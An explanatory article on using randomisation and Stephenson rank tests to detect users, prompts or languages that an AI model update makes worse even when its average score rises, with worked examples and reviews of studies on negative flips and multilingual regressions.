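# Rank tests for finding users and prompts that a better-on-average AI system makes worse

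## What does comparing averages measure, and what can it hide?

A rank test is a statistical test that uses the order of scores instead of the scores themselves. Researchers use rank tests to compare two groups, such as patients who took a drug and patients who did not. AI developers make a similar comparison when they consider replacing one version of a system with another. They usually average scores over users or test prompts and count the version with the higher average as better. But a system can raise the average and still serve some users worse, or lose quality in one language. Stephenson rank statistics, which put extra weight on extreme scores, can sometimes reveal such harm even when the average and the standard rank test both indicate an improvement. The theory comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. No published study appears to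 have applied Stephenson statistics to AI systems.

### Individual effects and the average effect

A unit is a user, prompt or conversation that an experiment compares under the old and new systems. Each unit has two possible quality scores, Y(0) under the old system and Y(1) under the new one. The individual effect is Y(1) − Y(0), and a negative effect is a harm. Ding (2023) sets these scores out in the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* as a table with one row per unit and one column per system. Every causal effect is a function of the scores in that table.

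The average effect is the sum of the individual effects divided by the number of units. The average of the differences always equals the difference between the averages, which is not true of medians. An evaluator can therefore estimate the average effect from one average per system, without knowing any unit's individual effect. Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023), in *Causal quartets*, list this among the reasons why averages dominate practice. Another reason is that, under reasonable assumptions, estimating how an effect differs between groups takes 16 times as many units as estimating the overall effect.

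The price is that very different sets of individual effects share one average. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, points out that a gain of 2 percentage points between model versions fits at least three patterns. Take five hypothetical prompts with scores from 0 to 100. The new system might do slightly better on all of them:

| Prompt | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
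| Old score | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 70 |
| New score | 62 | 67 | 72 | 77 | 82 | 72 |
| Individual effect | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |

It might do much better on one prompt and no differently on the rest:

| Prompt | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old score | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 70 |
| New score | 60 | 65 | 80 | 75 | 80 | 72 |
| Individual effect | 0 | 0 | +10 | 0 | 0 | +2 |

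Or large gains and large losses might nearly cancel:

| Prompt | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old score | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 70 |
| New score | 72 | 76 | 56 | 88 | 68 | 72 |
| Individual effect | +12 | +11 | −14 | +13 | −12 | +2 |

A leaderboard would show the same rise from 70 to 72 in each case. Real updates do mix gains and losses, as Cacioli found in both model pairs in that study.

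A positive average can also hide harm to a small group. If 950 of 1,000 users gain 3 points and the other 50 lose 17, the average effect is again +2. Harm to a small share of units under a positive average is called a localised regression. *Beyond ATE* (Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi, 2025) gives the example of an interface feature that makes experienced users more productive but confuses newcomers and drives them away.

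When each outcome is either right or wrong, or alive or dead, the average change can differ from the change in every individual's outcome. Gelman and colleagues discuss a doctor who expected a drug to raise survival by 25 percentage points, say from 30% to 55%. Among 1,000 patients, that could mean that 300 live either way, 450 die either way and the drug saves 250. It could also mean that the drug saves 350 people and kills 100.

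### Which scores an experiment shows

An A/B test assigns each unit at random to the old or the new system. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable on average, so the difference between their mean scores is an unbiased estimate of the average effect, even if nobody understands how the system works inside. But the test records only one of each unit's two scores. A user who got the new system has a score under that system, Y(1), but none under the old one, Y(0). Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, call this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", a term from Paul Holland.

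Giving the same user the old system in March and the new one in April does not supply the missing score. Ding gives the example of a person whose headache persisted without aspirin on one occasion and went away with aspirin on another. The second headache might have gone away anyway. In the experiment, the same person at two times therefore counts as two units, each with one score missing. Likewise, a user who switches systems brings new tasks and habits from the earlier system.

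Individual effects are easier to measure for prompts than for users, because both systems can answer the same prompt and an evaluator can subtract one score from the other. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), which used a GPT model to simulate survey respondents, lists the ability to observe the same subject with and without a treatment among the main advantages of simulated subjects. But a language model can answer the same prompt differently on each run, so a single difference in scores reflects both the individual effect and chance. Evaluators can reduce this noise by running each prompt many times and averaging the scores. Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that these repeated runs have no human equivalent, because people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts.

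Pairing also makes the estimate of the average effect more precise. The variance of the difference between two scores A and B is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), so pairing reduces the variance when two models tend to score low on the same questions. They usually do, which is why Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the reduction "free". Wang calculates the gain for models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. To reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, two models' averages must differ by about 11 points without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and repeated answers.

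A/B tests are still useful because a paired comparison covers only the prompts someone chose to include, and it scores answers rather than what happens to a person over weeks of use.

### Randomisation tests, p-values and power

Two groups can differ by chance. A randomisation test, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, calculates how large a difference chance alone could produce. Suppose an A/B test randomly assigns three of its six users to the new system. The last row of the table gives each score's badness rank, which is 1 for the best score and highest for the worst.

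| User | P | Q | R | S | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | new | new | old | new | old | old |
| Score | 88 | 80 | 74 | 72 | 70 | 60 |
| Badness rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The new system averages 80 and the old one 68, a difference of 12. The test first assumes a sharp null, a hypothesis that every individual effect equals a stated value, here zero. Under that hypothesis, user R, who scored 74 with the old system, would also have scored 74 with the new one. The analyst can fill in every other user's missing score the same way, then compute the difference in averages that any other assignment of users to systems would have produced.

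There are 20 ways to randomly assign three of the six users to the new system. Picking P, Q and R gives a difference of 13.3, the actual draw gives 12, and the other 18 give less. The p-value is the share of possible assignments whose result is at least as extreme as the observed one, here 2/20 = 0.10. By convention, researchers reject the null when the p-value is 0.05 or lower, so the data from these six users are not enough to reject it.

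The calculation requires knowing how units were assigned to groups, but no assumption about how the scores are distributed. There are more than 10^29 ways to split 100 units into two equal groups, so in practice software draws a large random sample of the possible assignments. Athey and Imbens do this for a job-training programme with 445 people, where the trained group later earned about 1,790 dollars more on average, and get a p-value of 0.0044. This is evidence against the claim that the programme changed nobody's earnings. That claim is narrower than a bounded null, which for an AI update would be the hypothesis that no individual effect is negative.

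Power is the probability that a test rejects its null when the null is false. With three users per group, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, so a test at the 5% level rejects only if all three new-system users outscore all three old-system users. Suppose six users would score 60, 62, 64, 66, 68 and 70 with the old system. If the new system adds 3 points for everyone, the test rejects in only 2 of the 20 possible assignments of users to groups, so the power is 10%. If it adds 9 points, the test rejects in 14, and the power is 70%. Fisher's example, in which a lady tries to tell which four of eight cups of tea had the milk poured first, is similarly coarse. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (2019) gives the two lowest attainable levels as 1/70 and 17/70, so the test doesn't reject if she makes even a single mix-up.

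A rule of thumb for larger experiments is that 80% power requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. Gelman and colleagues apply this rule to the doctor's trial. With 126 patients in two equal groups, the standard error is at most 8.9 percentage points, so the trial could reliably detect a gain of 25 points but not one of 10.

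### The Wilcoxon test

A randomisation test works with any statistic, but the choice of statistic determines which kinds of effect the test is likely to detect. The Wilcoxon test, the standard rank test, adds up the ranks of the units that received the new system. For the six users above, the badness ranks sum to 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. The possible sums run from 6 to 15, with an average of 10.5 under the sharp null. Two assignments give 7 or less, so the p-value is again 0.10. The sum equals 6 plus the number of pairings of a new score with an old score in which the new score is worse. Here that happens in one of the nine pairings (72 against 74).

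Ranks limit the influence of outliers. A logging error that turned 88 into 880 would badly distort the difference in means but leave the rank sum at 7. For the same reason, the test is insensitive to how bad a bad score is. In a group of 1,000, the worst score has weight 1,000 and the second worst has weight 999, however far apart the two scores are.

Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues (2021), in *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null*, note that both the difference in means and the Wilcoxon test have their greatest power when the effect is the same for every unit. If every user gains 3 points, they all contribute evidence in the same direction. If 950 users gain 3 points and 50 lose 17, the losses offset part of the gains, leaving an average gain of 2 points. A larger experiment would only make that average look more certain.

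A significant Wilcoxon result is also harder to interpret when the effect is not a constant shift. As *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* explains, the null hypothesis is then about the probability that a random score from one group exceeds a random score from the other. Two groups with equal means and medians can produce a small p-value if their spreads differ.

### Effect quantiles and differences between quantiles

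An obvious remedy is to look at the low end of the scores as well as the middle, for instance by comparing the tenth percentile under each system. This gives a difference between the quantiles of two groups. An effect quantile is something else: an individual effect at a given place in the ordering of all individual effects, such as the third most negative. Five hypothetical users show how far apart the two can be:

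| User | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old score | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 70 |
| New score | 82 | 62 | 67 | 72 | 77 | 72 |
| Individual effect | +22 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | +2 |

The lowest score rises from 60 to 62, the median from 70 to 72 and the highest from 80 to 82. Every quantile improves by 2 points, yet four users out of five are worse off and the median individual effect is −3. A new score beats an old one in 15 of the 25 possible pairings, so the Wilcoxon test also favours the new system. Both lists of scores are the same as in the case where every prompt gained 2 points. Even an enormous A/B test could not distinguish the two cases, because it could recover both lists but not which old and new scores belong together.

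A drop in a low quantile is just as easy to misread. Suppose the new scores of users A to E are 72, 76, 80, 82 and 50. User A, who had the lowest score under the old system, rose from 60 to 72, while user E fell from 80 to 50. The lowest score therefore fell by 10 points, even though the user who previously had it improved. If the drop is not due to chance, it does show that somebody lost, because a quantile can't fall unless at least one individual score does. But a drop in the tenth percentile doesn't measure the effect on any particular user.

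Quantile differences between two systems match individual effects if every unit has the same rank under both. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* (2022) calls this condition rank invariance. Athey and Imbens consider it implausible in many settings and generally impossible to test with the data.

They nonetheless prefer differences between quantiles for most policy questions. They argue that a policymaker who must choose one treatment for everybody needs only the two overall distributions of outcomes, although individual effects may matter more in some cases, such as legal ones. This argument is sound if only the resulting spread of scores matters, but it is weaker for a product that people already rely on. Four of the five users in the table could fairly complain that the update made the product worse for them.

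## How often do updates that raise the average make some prompts worse?

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared five updates of open models on six benchmarks. The average score rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but in each comparison, between about 2% and 14% of all prompts went from a right answer to a wrong one. Some of those losses are real and others are due to chance, and the counts alone don't show which are which.

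### Negative flips

A negative flip is a prompt that the old system answers correctly and the new one answers incorrectly. The term comes from image recognition. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. Each copy labelled 78.3% of the images correctly, but the two disagreed on 10.4% of all images. If each copy was right in half of those disagreements, replacing one with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of images without changing the average. Even replacing the much older AlexNet with a far more accurate network caused negative flips on about 3% of images.

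*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern in language tasks. Retraining the language model BERT with a different random seed caused negative flips on 2.3% to 4.2% of examples in four tasks. Moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy at spotting duplicate questions by 0.35 percentage points but caused negative flips on 2.8% of examples, eight times the gain.

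In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) studied updates to large language models, such as Llama 1 to Llama 2, after tuning each version for the same task. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, accuracy rose from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the questions flipped from right to wrong, so another 10.44% must have flipped from wrong to right. In a summarisation task, the average score rose from 32.1 to 32.3, but 49% of the summaries scored lower than before. Negative flips were most common when the two versions had similar accuracy. Echterhoff and colleagues then trained an add-on that imitates the old model wherever the add-on itself makes mistakes, which cut negative flips by up to 40%. A later paper, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), deals with image classifiers that have to learn new categories, which makes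 flips especially likely.

### Flip rates in recent updates

Sheng and Lu used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each version answered each prompt once, always choosing the most probable next token. The benchmarks cover multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), mathematics (GSM8K and the harder MATH) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP). The table shows the percentage of the old version's correct answers that the new version got wrong, with the change in average accuracy in brackets.

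| Update | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | 29.3 (+2.1) | 41.5 (+4.5) | 2.6 (+3.1) | 5.2 (+7.5) | 12.0 (+1.2) | 13.5 (+2.8) |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | 29.1 (−0.6) | 29.4 (+1.1) | 8.1 (+4.8) | 20.0 (+23.6) | 19.8 (+6.1) | 10.1 (+2.2) |
| Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | 28.3 (+1.8) | 30.2 (+1.3) | 23.6 (+12.7) | 55.2 (+1.8) | 23.3 (+13.0) | 14.0 (+9.4) |
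| Qwen 2 → 2.5 | 27.4 (+8.2) | 44.9 (+2.5) | 4.2 (+9.2) | 6.1 (+19.6) | 10.4 (+6.1) | 11.7 (+8.5) |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | 24.7 (+14.2) | 47.2 (+7.6) | 4.9 (+35.6) | 17.7 (+32.0) | 25.4 (+18.3) | 12.9 (+15.0) |

These rates look higher than the earlier ones partly because they use a different denominator. Yan and colleagues divide by all test items, while Sheng and Lu divide by the items that the old version got right. The 55.2% for Mistral on MATH is 248 of the 449 problems that the old version got right, but those 248 are only 5% of the benchmark's 5,000 problems. The rate for Qwen 2.5 to 3 on MMLU-Pro is lower, at 29.3%, but it amounts to 12% of all the questions.

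Guessing also raises the rate. The models' accuracy on GPQA was close to the 25% expected from random answers. A model that guesses among four options will, on average, miss three quarters of the questions it previously guessed correctly, so many of the GPQA flips may be due to chance.

Sheng and Lu mainly aimed to predict which prompts would flip. On MMLU-Pro, the new version's confidence in its answer worked well among prompts that the old version had got right. By this measure, a randomly chosen flip looked riskier than a randomly chosen non-flip 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But developers often don't know which live answers were right, and across all prompts the figure fell to between 59% and 63%. For harder mathematics and code, measuring how differently the two versions rated the same text often helped. No signal was best for every task or every update, and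 combining several rarely beat the best single one. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of prompts back to the old version. In the three cases they report in detail, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points.

Commercial models show negative flips too. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive models grade how relevant a passage is to a search query and compared the results with human grades. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the human grades more often than version 3.1, but it got some cases wrong that 3.1 had graded correctly, a regression rate of 5.7%. Yu and colleagues describe this rate as a share of the earlier correct grades, but their Llama figures only add up as shares of all cases. The update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash raised agreement under both sets of instructions they tried,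 but the regression rate was 4.8% with a simple prompt and 11.5% with a detailed rubric.

### Repeated runs and the reliable change index

A model's answers vary from run to run, so Cacioli ran each version ten times on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, split equally among physics, law, psychology and economics. To decide which changes were larger than noise, Cacioli applied the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has changed by more than the questionnaire's error.

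Let p be the share of a question's ten runs that are correct. For each version, the measurement error is SEM = SD(p) × √(1 − r), where SD(p) is the spread of p across questions and r is the reliability, estimated from how well two halves of the runs agree. The error of a difference is S = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²), and the index is (p_new − p_old) / S. A question counts as reliably improved if its index is above 1.96 and reliably deteriorated if it is below −1.96.

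Many questions could not show a change because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong. Cacioli reports results with and without them:

| | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 → 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 37.0% → 38.6% | 44.9% → 47.7% |
| All 2,000 questions: improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| All 2,000 questions: deteriorated | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Analysable questions | 952 | 652 |
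| Analysable questions: improved | 33.7% | 46.9% |
| Analysable questions: deteriorated | 28.4% | 39.0% |

The Llama figures are inconsistent. The shares of all questions imply that 426 questions changed, while the shares of analysable questions imply 591, even though excluding unchanged questions can't increase the number that changed. Between 10% and 14% of all questions got worse, depending on which count is correct. The Qwen figures are consistent.

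The changes varied by subject. Llama 3.1 gained in three of the four subjects, but in physics only 0.66 questions improved for every one that got worse. Qwen 3 gained in physics but lost in law, where the ratio was 0.80. A law firm that chose Qwen 3 for its higher average would have got a model worse at law questions.

Cacioli also compared the Llama results with a single run per version. Of the 329 questions that the single runs flagged as changed, the index classed 83 (25%) as unchanged. The single runs also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that the index classed as changed. For most of the missed questions, the success rate presumably moved substantially without changing the most probable answer.

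The index reports reliable changes too readily for some questions. With ten runs, p moves in steps of 0.1, and in both model pairs a change of 0.2 is enough to count as reliable. If both versions of a model have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two batches of ten runs will differ by two or more correct answers about half the time, and the index would report a reliable change each time. This happens because S is a single value for all questions, and the many questions with no variation pull it down. Cacioli considers the single value conservative because separate values for each level of difficulty flagged even more changes, but this calculation suggests the opposite for questions of middling difficulty.

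Noise between runs is less likely to produce larger changes. The same 50% question would shift by five or more answers in ten by chance only about 4% of the time. The median shift among changed questions was five answers in ten for Llama and nine in ten for Qwen, so noise can't explain most of the Qwen changes.

Cacioli checked the counts against chance by shuffling the version labels 1,000 times. The 270 deteriorated Llama questions exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled counts, which was 229, but the 254 deteriorated Qwen questions fell short of their threshold of 299. Swapping the labels on a question turns a gain into an equally large loss, so the shuffle appears to test only whether losses outnumber gains. If each of the 560 changed Qwen questions had an equal chance of going up or down, the 95th percentile would be about 299, which matches the reported threshold. An update with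 306 real gains and 254 real losses would therefore fail the test. The Llama threshold of 229 is consistent with 426 changed questions. With 591 changed questions, the threshold would be about 315, which is more than 270, so the significant Llama result probably comes from mixing the two counts of changed questions.

### Regression toward the middle

Extreme scores are partly luck, so they tend to be less extreme when the test is repeated. A score of ten out of ten on a question can't rise, and if the model's true success rate on that question is 90%, the next ten runs will probably include a mistake.

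Both effects appear in Cacioli's data. Among analysable questions, 163 of those that Llama 3 got right at most 20% of the time improved and none deteriorated, while 105 of those it got right at least 80% of the time deteriorated and none improved. The exclusion rule exaggerates this contrast, because a question that Llama 3 always got wrong stays in the analysis only if the new version got it right at least once.

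Negative flip rates have the same weakness, because they start from the prompts that the old version got right. Imagine 1,000 prompts, each with a 50% chance of a correct answer under both versions. In one run, the old version gets about 500 right, and the new version gets about 250 of those wrong. The flip rate is 50%, even though no prompt's chance of a correct answer has changed. Always choosing the most probable token makes the answers repeatable, but it doesn't make close calls less arbitrary, as the flips from a changed random seed show. A fairer baseline would be the number of flips between two batches of sampled runs from the old version, or between two copies trained with different seeds.

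Regression toward the middle explains the losses in physics and law less well. Cacioli argues that it doesn't depend on subject matter, so it should not lower physics scores in one model family and law scores in the other. This argument isn't conclusive, because the families started from different scores in each subject. But each subject's average comes from 5,000 runs per version, so luck in individual runs largely cancels out. Patterns across many related prompts are better evidence of harm than any single flip.

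### Losses in particular languages

Language is one such pattern. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, studied a model with 30 billion parameters that the company Gnani.AI built for English and eight Indian languages. They compared it before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, structured output, office tools and multiple-choice questions. Most scores rose, but some Indian-language scores fell sharply:

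| Benchmark | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.7 | 84.8 | +36.1 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, Indian languages (IndicMMLU-Pro) | 47.1 | 68.9 | +21.8 |
| Answers from a given passage, English (XQuAD) | 67.2 | 78.9 | +11.7 |
| Answers from a given passage, Indian languages (XQuAD) | 36.5 | 17.2 | −19.3 |
| Answers from a given passage, Indian languages (IndicQA) | 26.4 | 17.7 | −8.6 |

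On the Indian-language version of XQuAD, the share of answers written in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. More lenient marking barely changed the score. The harm depended on both language and task, so averaging over Indian languages or over reading tasks would not have located it. About 95% of the large gain in mathematics came with a rise in answers in the format that the marking program expected, while accuracy among those answers hardly changed.

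A sister model with extra Indian-language training scored higher than the released model on all four Indian-language benchmarks where scores had fallen, but 13.9 points lower on MMLU-Pro and 13.1 points lower on a coding test. The two models had nearly the same average across all benchmarks. Raj and colleagues trained each model only once and give no margins of error for the benchmark changes, though a 19-point fall is hard to attribute to noise. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) also found large losses in some languages or tasks after reinforcement learning, while others held steady or improved.

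Compression can have a similar effect. Developers often store a model's weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026), 4-bit compression slightly improved the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 in English (66.0% to 66.2%) and Russian (61.2% to 62.8%). But accuracy fell by 7 points in Swahili, 3.9 in Japanese and 3.6 in Chinese. The average over all eight languages fell by about 2 points, but an English-only test would have hidden the loss. The worst-hit language also varied by model. A Gemma 4 model lost 11.4 points in Arabic and 3.9 in Hindi.

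*Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) found that 3-bit compression did the most damage in languages with non-Latin scripts, and only modest extra damage in French and Spanish. The pattern also held for larger models in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024), where compressing a 103-billion-parameter model lowered performance by 0.7% in languages with Latin scripts and 1.9% in others. One compressed 35-billion-parameter model improved by 1.3% on average.

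### From prompts to users

Most of the detailed prompt-level evidence comes from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Stronger models consistently answer more benchmark questions correctly, which leaves fewer that they get right only some of the time, so their flip rates could be quite different. The results can also depend on the set-up. The update from Llama 3 to 3.1 raised the MMLU-Pro average by 1.6 points in Cacioli's study but lowered it by 0.6 in Sheng and Lu's, which used more questions and one run each.

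None of these studies measured harm to users. Each user sends many prompts, so scattered gains and losses partly cancel. Suppose an update fixes 12% of prompts and breaks 10%, at random. About 30% of users who each send 100 prompts would get fewer correct answers than before, compared with about 8% of users who each send 1,000. If the broken prompts are mostly in Swahili or about law, the losses don't cancel for the people who send those prompts, and they add up with more use.

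## What is a Stephenson rank statistic?

If an update badly harms a small group of users, the lowest scores in an A/B test should come mostly from the new system. A Stephenson rank statistic measures whether they do. Like the Wilcoxon statistic, it adds up the weights of the users who received the new system, but its weights rise much more steeply toward the worst scores.

### The definition and what it counts

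Suppose that an A/B test has N users, with badness ranks from 1 (best) to N (worst). Before seeing the scores, the analyst chooses a subset size s, a whole number of at least 2. The statistic is then

Σ C(r − 1, s − 1),

where the sum runs over the badness ranks r of the new system's users. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. Users with a rank below s therefore have no weight at all.

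The weight for rank r is the number of subsets of s users, regardless of which system they had, in which the user with rank r has the worst score. The other s − 1 members must come from the r − 1 users with better scores, so the weight is C(r − 1, s − 1). The statistic is therefore the number of subsets of s users whose worst member used the new system.

The six users from the earlier randomisation test are few enough to check by hand:

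| User | P | Q | R | S | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | new | new | old | new | old | old |
| Badness rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Weight with s = 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Weight with s = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

With s = 3, the new system's users have a total weight of 0 + 0 + 3 = 3. The 3 counts the subsets in which S has the worst score, which are PQS, PRS and QRS. There are 20 subsets of three users, and if the systems made no difference, a new-system user would have the worst score in 10 of them on average. The total of 3 is below 10, so these users show no sign of harm.

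As in the earlier randomisation test, the p-value is the share of assignments with a statistic at least as large as the observed one. Here that share is 19/20. Repeating the test for a range of assumed effects also bounds the worst harm.

Most papers on these statistics test for unusually large benefits, so they give the highest rank to the highest score. Reversing the order turns the same formula into a test for harm. The order needs no reversal when higher scores are worse. *Beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and Miratrix, 2017) discusses such a case, a trial of whether a new drug causes anyone more pain than an existing one.

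Dividing the statistic by C(N, s) gives the probability that the worst of s randomly chosen users had the new system. *Design of Observational Studies* (Rosenbaum, 2010) interprets a study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer this way. The study matched 344 pairs of similar women, one treated by a medical oncologist and the other by a gynaecologic oncologist. The median number of weeks with toxic side effects was similar in the two groups. But after adjustment for differences between pairs, the woman with the most toxicity among the four in two randomly chosen pairs was a medical oncologist's patient 65% of the time. Among the 40 women in 20 pairs, the figure was 90%. Chance alone would give 50% in both cases.

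### Subset size and the Wilcoxon test

With s = 2, the weight C(r − 1, 1) is r − 1, so the statistic is the Wilcoxon rank sum minus the number of users on the new system. For the six users above, that is 7 − 3 = 4. If the experiment fixes the size of each group in advance, the number subtracted is the same for every assignment, so the two tests always give the same p-value. Kim, Su and colleagues (2026) therefore call them equivalent in *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics*. Caughey and colleagues write "almost equivalent" because they also allow experiments that flip a coin for each user, where the group sizes vary.

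As s grows, the weight moves toward the worst scores. The table shows how this works for 40 users, with the worst user's weight set to 100:

| Badness rank | s = 2 | s = 5 | s = 10 | s = 20 | s = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (worst) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 39 | 97 | 90 | 77 | 51 | 0 |
| 35 | 87 | 56 | 25 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 30 | 74 | 29 | 4.7 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 20 | 49 | 4.7 | 0.04 | under 0.01 | 0 |
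| Share of all weight held by the five worst | 24% | 51% | 78% | 98% | 100% |

Rank r − 1 has (r − s)/(r − 1) times the weight of rank r. With N = 40 users and s = 20, the second-worst user has 20/39 of the worst user's weight, and the third-worst has half of the second-worst user's. The worst user has s/N of the total weight, which is 5% when s = 2 and 50% when s = 20.

The same s concentrates the weight less in a larger experiment. If a harmed group makes up a fraction q of all users and has the worst scores, a random subset of size s misses the group with probability about (1 − q)^s, so the group holds about 1 − (1 − q)^s of the weight. A group of 50 users out of 1,000 holds about 10% of the weight with s = 2, 23% with s = 5 and 64% with s = 20. In the matched cancer study, where the test ranks pairs by the size of the difference between the two women, Rosenbaum notes that the test gives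 almost no weight to the 100 or so smallest differences with s = 5, and almost none to the smallest 300 of the 344 with s = 20.

The weights also depend on how many units an experiment ranks together, which matters if it randomises users separately within each language. With s = 5, the worst of 1,000 English-speaking users has a weight of C(999, 4), about 41 billion, while the worst of 100 Swahili-speaking users has a weight of C(99, 4), about 3.8 million. Adding the two statistics would make the worst English score count about 11,000 times as much as the worst Swahili score. *Treatment Effect Quantiles in Stratified Randomized Experiments and Matched Observational Studies* (Su and Li, 2022) allows a different subset size for each group, and Kim and colleagues rescale the ranks and weight the groups so that small groups still count.

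### An example with 40 users

Suppose that 20 users receive the old system and 20 the new one, with these hypothetical results:

| Users | Number | Scores | Badness ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system, high scores | 15 | 81 to 95 | 1 to 15 |
| Old system | 20 | 51 to 70 | 16 to 35 |
| New system, low scores | 5 | 40 to 44 | 36 to 40 |

The new system averages 76.5 and the old one 60.5. The gain of 16 points has a standard error of 4.8, so the t statistic, which is the gain divided by its standard error, is about 3.3. In the Wilcoxon test, a low sum of the new system's badness ranks counts in its favour. The sum is 310, which is 2.7 standard deviations below the 410 expected by chance (the standard deviation is 37). Both tests would support releasing the new system.

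The Stephenson test for harm gives very different results depending on s:

| Subset size | Subsets whose worst member used the new system | p-value for harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.2% | 0.997 |
| 5 | 51.1% | 0.46 |
| 20 | 97.6% | 0.0236 |
| 40 | 100% | 0.5 |

The p-values for s = 2 and s = 5 are normal approximations, and the other two are exact.

The result for s = 20 follows from adding up the weights. The weights of ranks 1 to 35 sum to C(35, 20), about 3.25 billion, because they count every subset of 20 users that excludes the five worst. In the observed data, all of that weight belongs to the old system's users, and the rest of the total belongs to the new system's users. Another assignment gives a statistic at least as large only if the weights in its old group sum to no more than C(35, 20).

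Rank 36 alone has a weight of C(35, 19), about 4.06 billion, and ranks 37 to 40 have more. If even one of the five worst users falls in the old group, that group has too much weight. If none of them does, it has at most 3.25 billion. So the assignments that count toward the p-value are exactly those that put all five worst users in the new group. In these assignments, the 20 old-system users all come from the other 35, which leaves C(35, 20) possibilities out of C(40, 20):

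p = C(35, 20) / C(40, 20) = (20/40) × (19/39) × (18/38) × (17/37) × (16/36) = 0.0236.

If the update made no difference to anyone, random assignment would put all five of the worst users on the new system about once in 42 experiments. (The p-value matches the 2.4% of subsets whose worst member used the old system, but only because the subset size happens to equal the size of the old group.)

When s = 20 and the five worst-scoring users are all on the new system, the p-value is at most 0.0236, however well the new system's other fifteen users score. Those fifteen users' high scores do dominate the mean and the Wilcoxon test.

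Like the Wilcoxon test, this test ignores the size of the losses. If the five low scores were 46 to 50, the worst would be only 5 points below the worst old score, but the p-value would be the same.

But the test's result can depend heavily on the single worst user. Suppose the old-system user who scored 51 had scored 39 instead. The new system would still have the next five worst users, but the p-value would rise from 0.024 to 0.51, because the worst user has half of the total weight and would now be on the old system.

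With larger values of s, the test depends on even fewer users. With s = 36, the p-value is still 0.0236, because ranks 36 to 40 all have some weight. With s = 37, only the four worst users count, and the p-value rises to 0.053. It rises further to 0.115 with s = 38 and 0.244 with s = 39. With s = 40, the only possible subset contains everybody, so only the worst user counts. That user falls in the new group in half of all assignments, so the p-value is 0.5 if they had the new system and 1 otherwise, whatever the scores are.

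This limit of one half comes from the equal group sizes. If only one user in 20 received the new system, the worst user would fall in that group by chance 5% of the time, so the p-value could be as low as 0.05.

The value 0.0236 is valid only if the analyst fixed the subset size, s = 20, before looking at these scores.

### Ties

The definition requires every user to have a different rank, but many AI scores are tied. If users rate a system from one to five stars, dozens may share the lowest rating.

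Breaking ties by the order of the data file can produce a tiny p-value even when the two groups have identical scores. Suppose that all 40 users give the same score and that the file lists the old system's 20 users first. The new system's users would get the 20 highest ranks, 21 to 40, and the test with s = 20 would give a p-value of about one in 138 billion. Caughey and colleagues recommend putting tied units in a random order because real data files often list one group before the other. Ties can also appear in scores that were all different at first. To test whether the update changed everyone's score by, say, −3 points, the analyst adds 3 to each new score, which can make some of them equal to old ones.

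Ordering tied scores at random also ensures that each rank from 1 to N is used exactly once. The weights are then the same whatever the scores are, so the statistic's distribution under random assignment depends only on s and the group sizes. Statisticians call such a statistic distribution-free. Caughey and colleagues' methods for effect quantiles rely on this property.

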